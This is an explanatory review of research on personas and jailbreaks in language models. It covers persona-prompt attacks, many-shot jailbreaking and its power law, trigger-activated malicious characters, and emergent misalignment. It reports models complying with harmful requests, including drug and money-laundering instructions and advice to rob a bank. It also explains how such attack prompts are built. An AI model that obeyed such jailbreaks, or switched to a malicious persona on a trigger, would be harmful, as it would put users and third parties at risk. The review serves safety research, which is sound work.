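Shah and colleagues' results are mixed in this respect. The highest rates across the three models were for promoting xenophobia (96.3%), disinformation campaigns (83.0%) and sexism (80.7%), and a character can do all of these just by expressing opinions. But when a person adjusted the prompts and continued the conversation, GPT-4 also gave detailed instructions for making methamphetamine and laundering money. Those examples were hand-picked, so they show that usable help was possible but not how often it occurred.

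Automatic judges make the distinction harder to measure. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) compared several ways of scoring jailbreaks with human judgments and found that most overestimated success, and that role-play text in a response could mislead a judge. Many jailbreaks failed because the responses were unhelpful, mainly due to irrelevant content that the attacks had added. Stronger models may differ, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that they keep their abilities under attack.

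Hate speech and propaganda don't fit the distinction well. A racist speech can do the same harm whether it comes from a villain or an anonymous author. Here it is better to ask whether training had made such text rare in the model's output. It had in *PersonaHate*, where the three models refused nearly all the direct requests, so the persona prompts did bring back suppressed behavior.

### Models that play villains badly

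If a persona prompt simply replaced the Assistant with another character, a model should play villains about as well as it plays heroes. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found that it doesn't. They took 800 characters from fiction and sorted them into four equal groups: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Other language models then listed every inconsistency with the character and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a portrayal was

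$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the largest single one, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the models already struggled with characters who were selfish but not outright malicious. By the formula, the 0.59 gap between paragons and villains corresponds to a little more than one extra point of severity, or roughly one additional minor inconsistency per portrayal.

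The models tended to replace scheming with anger. In one scene, a manipulative queen has to talk her way into a suspicious king's fortress. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote an exchange in which both characters were guarded.

Yi and colleagues attribute the models' weaker portrayals of villains to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. The explanation is plausible, but their evidence doesn't isolate it. They tested only finished chat models, so they can't compare how well the same models played villains before safety training. Scheming may simply be harder to write than courage. Yi and colleagues point to the low ranking of the Claude models, which they regard as strongly safety-trained, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored lower on villains than any Claude model. The results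 for individual traits are also mixed. Negative traits lowered scores more on average than positive ones, but among villains, loyalty and ambition lowered them more than cruelty and manipulation.

If safety training is the cause, the result fits Marks and colleagues' suggestion that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. A persona prompt would then only partly replace the Assistant. This wouldn't conflict with the jailbreak results, because the benchmark measures how well a model portrays a character and contains no requests for forbidden information. A model could play a thief badly and still correctly explain how to open a lock.

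### Training a safe character

Personas can weaken a model's safety, so some researchers have tried using them to strengthen it. In Deshpande and colleagues' study, asking ChatGPT to play "a good person" lowered its toxicity from 0.11 to 0.06, a small change compared with the increase from "a bad person".

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to switch into a second, honest persona when a particular piece of text appears. This persona reviews the main model's answer. The researchers attacked two open models with DAN and a newer technique. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the honest persona never approved a harmful answer. An automated tool that attacked the honest persona directly succeeded after an average of four attempts. A short addition to the trigger text protected the persona in one of the models.

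Pang and colleagues instead train the model's default character. A large language model first writes a description of an honest, kind and capable person. It then answers hundreds of questions as that person. Most of the questions come from personality and values questionnaires, and the model rewrites many of them as everyday situations. Pang and colleagues fine-tune a smaller model on these answers and a few refusals of harmful requests. The description never appears in the training data, so the smaller model has to learn the character from the answers.

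They justify the questionnaires with Bayes' rule. For a role $R$, a question $Q$ and an answer $A$,

$$P(R \mid Q, A) = \frac{P(A \mid Q, R)\,P(R)}{P(A \mid Q)}$$

An answer is strong evidence for a role if it is likely under that role but not under most others. Almost every character would name the same capital of France, so that answer is weak evidence of who is speaking. People differ much more on whether they make friends easily, so an answer to that question is stronger evidence. The persona selection model treats training examples the same way, as evidence about the Assistant's character.

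The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data, a mix of general conversations and plain refusals of the same harmful requests. When both started from a base model, safe-character training usually did better. On the DAN-style prompts, Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful answers 66.6% of the time before either treatment, 30.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 13.7% after safe-character training. Safe-character training also worked better when researchers forced the model's answer to begin with agreement, which suggests that it affected more of the answer than training on plain refusals did. It also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, although Llama still answered only 54% of them in full.

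Qwen2.5-3B did no better on the standard safety tests with the safe character than with plain refusals. On models that already had safety training, the safe character was often worse than plain refusals. The chat version of Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 7.2% of the DAN-style prompts before the extra training. The safe character left that figure unchanged, while plain refusals cut it to 1.3%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the existing training had given these models a character that the new one had to displace.

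On one model, LRC-4B, describing the safe character in the system prompt without any training lowered the average attack success rate from 37.2% to 33.0%. Plain refusal training lowered it to 22.2%, and safe-character training lowered it to 18.8%. Both kinds of training helped far more than the prompt, but safe-character training was only modestly better than refusal training.

It is also unclear whether the models acquired a character. Pang and colleagues gave them a personality questionnaire that was not in the training data and measured the entropy of each model's probabilities over the five possible answers. Entropy is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and about 1.61 when all five are equally likely. In Qwen2.5-3B, entropy fell from 1.15 to 0.73, so its answers became much more consistent, but it was no safer on the standard tests than after training on plain refusals. In Gemma2-2B,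 entropy barely changed, from 1.04 to 1.00, but the average attack success rate was 1.8%, compared with 7.7% after training on plain refusals. In these two models, then, a more consistent character did not coincide with safer behavior. Measurements inside the network could show more directly than a questionnaire whether training had installed a character.

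## Personas as measurable states inside the network

A model can answer a personality questionnaire consistently even if nothing inside it corresponds to a character. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for a character in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes and generates text. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in these numbers that controls refusal. Other researchers have since found directions for traits such as malice and for the Assistant persona.

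### Turning a character into a direction

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps. Researchers start with a trait, such as "evil", and write two opposing prompts, one that tells the model to be evil and one that tells it to be harmless. The model answers questions under both prompts. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fall short on either. For each remaining answer, they average the residual stream at one layer over all the answer's tokens. The persona vector at layer $l$ is the difference between the averages for the two groups:

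$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{+} - \bar{h}_l^{-}$$

Much of what the two groups have in common, such as grammar and subject matter, cancels out.

Researchers measure how strongly a new response shows the trait by projecting it onto the vector. They average the response's activations into one list $h$, multiply each number by the matching number in $v$ (scaled to length 1), and add up the products to get a single number, $\langle h, v \rangle$. Suppose a network kept only two numbers per token, and that evil answers averaged (3, 1) and harmless answers (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). A response that averages (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, which is closer to the evil answers' 3 than to the harmless answers' 1. The 4 has no effect because the two groups did not differ on that number. A real network keeps thousands of numbers per token, but the calculation is the same. Repeating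 it for each turn of a conversation shows whether the model is moving toward the trait or away from it.

Projection only shows that a direction accompanies a trait. To test whether the direction influences behavior, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model writes. If steering with a direction associated with malice makes the answers more malicious, the direction affects behavior.

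### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 275 roles, including editors, jesters and ghosts, in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each role, and the models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly while still calling itself an AI, or not at all. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations for each role that had enough responses, and did the same for responses the models gave as themselves.

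Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the characters differed most. The main direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. It was similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the others. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. The projection on this axis indicates whether the model is behaving as the Assistant (high) or as something else (low).

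Steering confirmed that the axis affects which character the model plays. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant end, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering further in that direction often made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

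The axis seems to come partly from pretraining. Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma chat model's responses through the Gemma base model and found nearly the same main directions. This is limited evidence, since both models processed the same text. In a better test, they steered two base models along the axis while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. These results suggest that safety training built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters the network had already learned, and added the knowledge that it is an AI.

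### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues measured how the projection changes during conversation by having other models play users, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The target models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. The messages that caused drift pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked it to describe its experiences, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model near the Assistant end.

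The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. A long conversation may therefore drift mainly because the user's messages become more personal or philosophical, rather than because the model builds up momentum. The evidence is inconclusive because the model's earlier replies also shape what the user writes next.

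Coding conversations may be less stable when they run long. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, mostly in self-description and tone. Some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps. The study measured behavior, not activations, so its results don't show whether the models moved along the Assistant Axis.

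Distance from the Assistant end also predicts harmful answers, but only moderately. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The first response's distance from the Assistant end correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character, not which character it has adopted.

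### Persona jailbreaks and capping

Lu and colleagues tested the three models on 1,100 persona jailbreaks from Shah and colleagues' dataset. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the harmful question came without a persona. Steering toward the Assistant end reduced harmful answers significantly. With steering, the models usually still engaged with the question but turned it toward something harmless.

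In one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, the first message cast the model as an information broker who helps clients with insider trading. Qwen complied, and its projection fell far below the Assistant's usual range. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, which required an invented life story. It rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might research investments, and eventually returned to the Assistant range, although the user never withdrew the original instruction. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. Qwen may refuse the passport question more readily anyway, but the projection had recovered before the user asked it. In this conversation, the jailbreak had not destroyed the Assistant persona, and ordinary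 requests brought it back.

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the initial fall. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations only when the projection drops below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the threshold is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2 units of the Assistant direction, raising the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, nothing changes. The cap worked best when applied at several layers at once, with the threshold set at the 25th percentile of projections across the researchers' collected responses, which is about the average projection for Assistant responses.

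Capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of tests, so the tradeoff may be worse on new ones. Because the starting rates were so high, a 60% cut would also leave more than a quarter of the jailbreaks working. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Capping also changed conversations without a jailbreak attempt. Llama had endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it treated the same messages as signs of serious distress.

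### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Fine-tuning can change a model's character more lastingly than a prompt can. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to misbehave on a narrow subject, such as insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated ones. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the broad misconduct largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what the examples implied about its author.

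The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so emergent misalignment can't just be fine-tuning wearing away refusals.

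Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed. This second network learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here 2.1 million. Each direction is a feature, and many correspond to recognizable ideas. The researchers compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and steered GPT-4o with each one. Ten had the strongest effect on misconduct.

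The strongest feature was one that Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. In chat data, it was strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Steering GPT-4o toward it produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and steering misaligned models away from it reduced their misconduct. Persona prompts and fine-tuning that causes misconduct seem to activate some of the same internal mechanisms. Wang and colleagues explain the spread of misconduct much as the persona selection model does. They propose that fine-tuning strengthens whichever personas from pretraining make bad advice likely.

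A single evil character doesn't explain everything, though, because several of the ten features concerned sarcasm, and training on different bad datasets activated different mixtures of features. For example, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction.

The change was also easy to reverse. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time, and the same amount of training on good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. A few examples could hardly have taught the model the well-behaved Assistant persona from scratch, so that persona must have survived the bad fine-tuning too.

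*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning made features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation more active, and features for refusal and Assistant identity less active. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one jailbreak-persona feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the selected features had any such effect. Fine-tuning on web documents that strongly activated these features, many of them stories about villains, did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same material did. The answers' format or machine-written style may therefore have mattered more than their subject.

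### Training a character directly

If emergent misalignment comes from a change of character, training on the character itself should have a stronger effect than training on mistakes. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers had a model answer users' questions about health, careers and cars as an evil character. Fine-tuning on these answers caused much more misconduct than fine-tuning on incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while fine-tuning on the evil character's answers barely changed them.

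The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Answers written by an evil character demonstrate malice directly, so it's unsurprising that a model learns malice from them. The finding that the model rarely misbehaved after training on incorrect advice also conflicts with Vetter and colleagues' results. They found that 23% to 27% of the same Llama model's answers were misaligned after training on subtly harmful advice. The two groups used different data and scoring rules, either of which can change the size of the effect considerably.

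Su and colleagues' other experiment bears more directly on revival. They fine-tuned models on 500 questions that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and were paired with malicious answers, and on 500 questions without a trigger that were paired with benign answers. The models then behaved normally until the trigger appeared, when they switched to the malicious character. The researchers had installed the hidden behavior themselves, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their password-locked models. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can switch on a stored character, but not that ordinary safety training leaves one behind.

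*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, in which bad fine-tuning partly damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. GPT-4o answered a personality questionnaire as 100 personas, and its robustness score fell by 77% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 57% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. The two explanations are compatible, since training could strengthen a bad character and blur the others at the same time.

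### What safety training changes

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors through the training of OLMo-3 7B. They could extract vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only impoliteness. The vectors for evil and sycophancy lost some of their effect later, during DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training only adjusts a persona's "volume". That fits suppression well, since the direction for evil still worked after the training meant to discourage it. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so the direction changed a good deal before safety training began.

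Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion from behavior alone. They gave seven pairs of base and trained models prompts that described a person and asked for a choice between two answers. Between prompts, they changed one attribute at a time, such as age or tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference moved:

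$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid P_1)}{p(B \mid P_1)} - \log\frac{p(A \mid P_2)}{p(B \mid P_2)}$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two versions of the prompt. They then estimated the gain, the number by which the base model's effect is multiplied to get the trained model's. Suppose describing a person as a risk-taker raises a base model's chance of choosing the riskier answer from 50% to 62%, an effect of 0.5. If the gain is 2, the effect in the trained model is 1.0, and it chooses the riskier answer 73% of the time.

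A persona attribute that favored an answer before training generally still favored it afterwards, but the strength of its effect changed much more. On average, effects were between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large in the trained model as in its base model, depending on the pair. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effects of gender. In the three models for which Zhou and colleagues could separate the training stages, one common multiplier described the change during DPO far better than the change during supervised fine-tuning. This agrees with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' description of DPO as a volume control.

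These results count against the view that training replaces many characters with one agent that no longer responds to personas. They don't establish how a villain persona would behave, because the personas were ordinary people and the questions were about opinions and decisions, not harmful help. The method would also miss a wholly new response to a persona, because a multiplier can't represent an effect that was absent before training.

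A role may also leave part of the Assistant in place. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B in its default mode, in four assigned roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and while writing stories. At the middle layer they studied, the default Assistant shared 44 features with the assigned roles but only 7 with the stories. Steering with certain features in an early layer made the Assistant reappear during a role-play and comment on how it would play the part. The evidence comes from a small model and few Assistant-specific features, but it could explain why Yi and colleagues' models played villains badly and why the Qwen broker returned to the Assistant so easily.

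### How far to trust the measurements

A large enough steering vector pushes the activations into states that no ordinary prompt reaches, so the resulting text may be weak evidence about the characters the model has learned. The mystical prose that Lu and colleagues got from extreme steering may be an example.

Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 randomly chosen features in each of three models. Average best rates of coherent misconduct were 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features they selected by meaning. So steering alone doesn't explain the effect.

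Nadaf tested persona directions by removing them as well as by steering with them. He had Qwen2.5-14B read each of its own responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The text was identical, so the difference in activations reflected only what the model had been told about the speaker. He extracted a small set of directions from these differences before any harmful fine-tuning. When he erased them throughout fine-tuning on bad data, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Erasing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

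This is stronger evidence that bad fine-tuning uses a structure that already exists. But erasing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the erasure may have blocked everything the fine-tuning taught, not just its spread to other behavior. Nadaf extracted the directions from an instruction-trained model, so it is unclear whether they came from pretraining.

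Successful steering alone doesn't identify the direction the network uses for evil or for the Assistant. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that some parts of an activation don't affect later layers, so many different vectors can have the same effect on the output. In two small models, adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector made little difference to the text. Two methods of computing a vector for the same trait produced vectors with similar effects, even though their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Those effects might also have been similar because neither vector did much, but the argument about later layers still holds.

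The Assistant Axis doesn't explain every change in behavior either. *Social Priors* (2026) studied fine-tuned models whose training changed how much they trusted and cooperated with others. All four versions had moved away from the Assistant end, the antisocial one farthest. Capping this drift lowered the prosocial model's transfers only from \$5.78 to \$5.55. The antisocial model's transfers fell from \$4.01 to \$3.29, although one would expect a return toward the Assistant to raise them.

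Most of these methods assume that a character corresponds to one or a few straight lines in activation space. Lu and colleagues think this assumption is probably flawed for the Assistant, since some of the character may be stored in other ways. They also used simulated users, and none of their three models was a frontier model or trained in extended reasoning. Results may also transfer poorly between models. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled the gains they had estimated for one model and applied them to another, the predictions were worse than those from a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Wang and colleagues could examine GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI, but outside researchers can't repeat such measurements on commercial models whose weights are private.

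## Many-shot prompting and its power law

A user can change how a chat model behaves without describing a character. Developers once turned a base model into a helpful Assistant by showing it fourteen sample conversations, and many-shot jailbreaking uses the same technique to attack a model that has had safety training. The attacker writes a fake dialogue in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, adds the request they want answered, and sends everything as a single prompt.

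Examples are also easier to study than persona prompts, because a researcher can double the number of examples and measure the effect, but has no obvious way to double the strength of a villain's description.

### A few examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, studied a short version of many-shot prompting, which they called the in-context attack. (This is Zeming Wei, not the Alexander Wei who led *Jailbroken*.) They picked 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, a list of about 500, and got harmful answers to them by attacking Vicuna, a small open model. They then put some of these requests and answers before a new harmful request and sent it all to four chat models.

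A June 2023 version of GPT-4 complied with none of the AdvBench requests when given no examples, 1% after five examples, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. Vicuna needed fewer examples, complying with 45% after five. The three open models had a context limit of 4,096 tokens, which left room for at most 15 examples, so the researchers couldn't test longer prompts on them.

The examples did not have to match the subject of the final request, but they came from the same list as the test requests and may have resembled them. On HarmBench, a separate benchmark, twenty examples raised GPT-4's rate from 11% to 65%, which is a large effect but smaller than the one on AdvBench.

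### Hundreds of examples

Once context windows had grown, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to hundreds of examples. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, generated the examples with a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They shuffled the questions and answers, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and put the target question at the end. The basic attack requires API access, because chat websites don't let users insert a made-up conversation history.

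They used three test sets. The first contained requests for help with malicious activities in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second contained yes-or-no questions that measure malevolent personality traits, mainly psychopathy. The third contained 568 harmless questions, such as whether the model knew anything about Cantonese opera. For this set, the examples in the prompt showed an assistant answering similar questions with insults.

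Anil and colleagues used another copy of Claude 2.0 to judge whether each answer to the malicious requests was harmful. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of a set of 2,000 answers. The table gives the percentage of Claude 2.0's answers that were harmful in each category.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
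| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

All of these rates are multiples of 1/256, so each seems to come from 256 attempts. The rates for up to eight shots therefore represent at most three harmful answers, which is within the judge's margin of error. At 205 shots the model complied with about two requests in five in the most resistant category and almost three in four in the least resistant.

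Anil and colleagues write that the attack on Claude 2.0 doesn't work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. The claim about 5 shots fits the malicious requests better than the insults, where the attack's success rate passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256. One possible reason is that the questions in the insult set were harmless, so nothing in them would have prompted a refusal.

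The researchers extended the prompts for malicious requests to nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no plateau in the rate of harmful answers across the four categories combined. The pattern is less clear within each category. Between 128 and 205 shots, the rate rose by more than 21 percentage points for deception but by only 3 for discrimination, or eight more harmful answers out of 256.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" uses the personality questions to compare five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Around 128 shots were enough to make all five give the psychopathic answer almost every time, which shows that the attack doesn't depend on one company's training methods. But the test is easy for an attacker, since the model only has to choose between yes and no, and guessing would produce the psychopathic answer half the time. Agreeing with a callous statement also doesn't help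 anyone commit a crime, so the results on malicious requests are better evidence that the attack brings back behavior developers worry about.

Part of the team repeated the experiment separately, using their own code and 200 requests from HarmBench. Their 128-shot prompts succeeded against Claude 2.0 in 31% of cases, compared with 2% for the best of the other attacks that HarmBench's developers had tried on this model. Adding other jailbreaks to the examples raised the success rate to around 40%.

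Anil and colleagues also combined their attack with one based on competing objectives, the first of the two failure modes in *Jailbroken*. They added an opening that promised a step-by-step response to every example and to the final question, and this raised the rate of harmful answers at every prompt length. They also tried adding a string of characters optimized to defeat refusals, which helped greatly when there were no examples and much less when there were many.

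All five models date from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post published with the research, reports that the company had already added some mitigations and warned other developers. The success rates therefore apply to models that did not yet have defenses against this attack.

### The formula

The underlying probabilities change much more smoothly than the rates in the table, which seem to show a threshold, with almost no effect up to eight shots and then a rapid rise. Anil and colleagues found this by measuring the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers they had already written. This measure can reveal a change in a behavior still too rare to appear in a test.

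For $n$ shots, with questions $q_i$ and harmful answers $a_i$, followed by a final question $q^*$ with harmful answer $a^*$, the quantity is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many different final questions and sets of examples. On all three test sets, the values followed a power law:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

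With one shot, $n^{-\alpha}$ equals 1 and the negative log-likelihood is $C + K$, so a larger $C$ means that the behavior is less likely at the start. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly additional examples make the behavior more likely. If $\alpha$ is 0, they have no effect, and if $\alpha$ is 1, doubling the number of examples halves $Cn^{-\alpha}$. $K$ is the value that the negative log-likelihood approaches as the number of examples grows without limit.

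If $K$ is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log \mathrm{NLL}(n) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

This is a straight line on log-log axes, with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$, so researchers often describe an attack by its intercept and slope. If $K$ is above 0, the line bends and levels off.

### A worked example

An invented model has $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, and its harmful answer is a single fixed reply, such as "yes". With one shot, the negative log-likelihood is 8, so the probability of the harmful answer is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. With 16 shots, $n^{-0.5}$ is one quarter, so the negative log-likelihood is 2 and the probability is about 14%. The next table also gives the chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once in 20 attempts.

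| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer | Chance of seeing it in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3.58 | 3% | 43% |
| 16 | 2.00 | 14% | 95% |
| 256 | 0.50 | 61% | nearly 100% |

The first five examples make the harmful answer more than 80 times as likely, but a tester who stops there will probably see no harmful answers and may conclude that examples have no effect on this model. Between 5 and 16 shots, the same power law continues to hold, and the probability becomes large enough to notice.

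The gains also get smaller. With this exponent, every fourfold increase in the number of shots halves the negative log-likelihood. Going from 1 shot to 256 raises the probability from almost zero to 61%, but reaching 90% would take nearly 5,800 shots.

Anil and colleagues suggest using the power law to forecast how long a prompt an attack would need. The forecast depends on an accurate estimate of $K$. Suppose another invented model has $C = 7$, $\alpha = 0.61$ and $K = 1$. Up to five shots, its negative log-likelihood stays within 0.1 of the first model's, so a researcher with noisy measurements could hardly tell them apart. At 256 shots, however, its probability is 29%, compared with the first model's 61%, and no number of examples could raise it above 37%. Tests with few shots can therefore mislead researchers even when they measure probabilities instead of counting harmful answers.

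### What the law measures

The formula doesn't directly predict the attack success rate, except for very short answers. The negative log-likelihood is summed over the tokens of one exact wording, so it ran to several hundred for the paragraph-long answers to malicious requests. A model can comply almost every time and still have a negligible chance of producing that exact text. For long answers, the researchers could tell from the law that harmful text was becoming more likely, but they still had to sample answers to measure how often the model complied.

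The law also describes an average of logarithms over many requests. One request that the model is very unlikely to answer can greatly raise this average, even if the model answers most of the others. The average success rate may then be much higher than the formula suggests.

There is a smaller problem at the other end of the curve. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as measuring the chance of a harmful answer with no examples, but the formula gives an infinite value when $n$ is 0. They also tried a modified version:

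$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

The added constant $n_c$ is roughly the number of shots at which the power law takes hold. With no examples, the value is $C + K$, which is finite. On an older family of models, this version fitted the psychopathy questions better at small numbers of shots. The researchers note that it might fit well simply because it has one more adjustable constant.

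In later measurements on other models, the attack success rate doesn't always rise steadily. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. When they put a malicious instruction before the examples, the success rate peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as they added more examples, and rose again near the maximum length. They concluded that context length mattered more than the number of examples.

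These results don't refute the power law, because Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks instead of measuring log-probabilities, and their instruction was itself a jailbreak attempt. But the results do mean we can't assume a longer prompt always works better. A law that fits the average probability of fixed answers may not predict what a newer model writes.

### Examples from a different subject

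An attacker may have no examples of the kind of crime they want information about. Anil and colleagues tested whether examples from other categories would work, using final questions about deception and no deception examples in the prompt. The attack failed when the examples came only from the discrimination category. When they came from all the categories except deception, it worked about as well as it did with matching examples.

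The other categories showed a similar pattern, but mismatched examples lowered the success rate more. With varied examples from other subjects, the rate was usually lower than with matching examples, though it still rose as the researchers added shots. Anil and colleagues speculate that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak.

This experiment helps determine whether examples revive a behavior or teach it. The examples contained no deception, so the model must already have had the content of its deceptive answers. It seems to have picked up a general willingness to comply from the prompt, which examples confined to discrimination evidently didn't convey. One explanation is that varied examples are better evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking.

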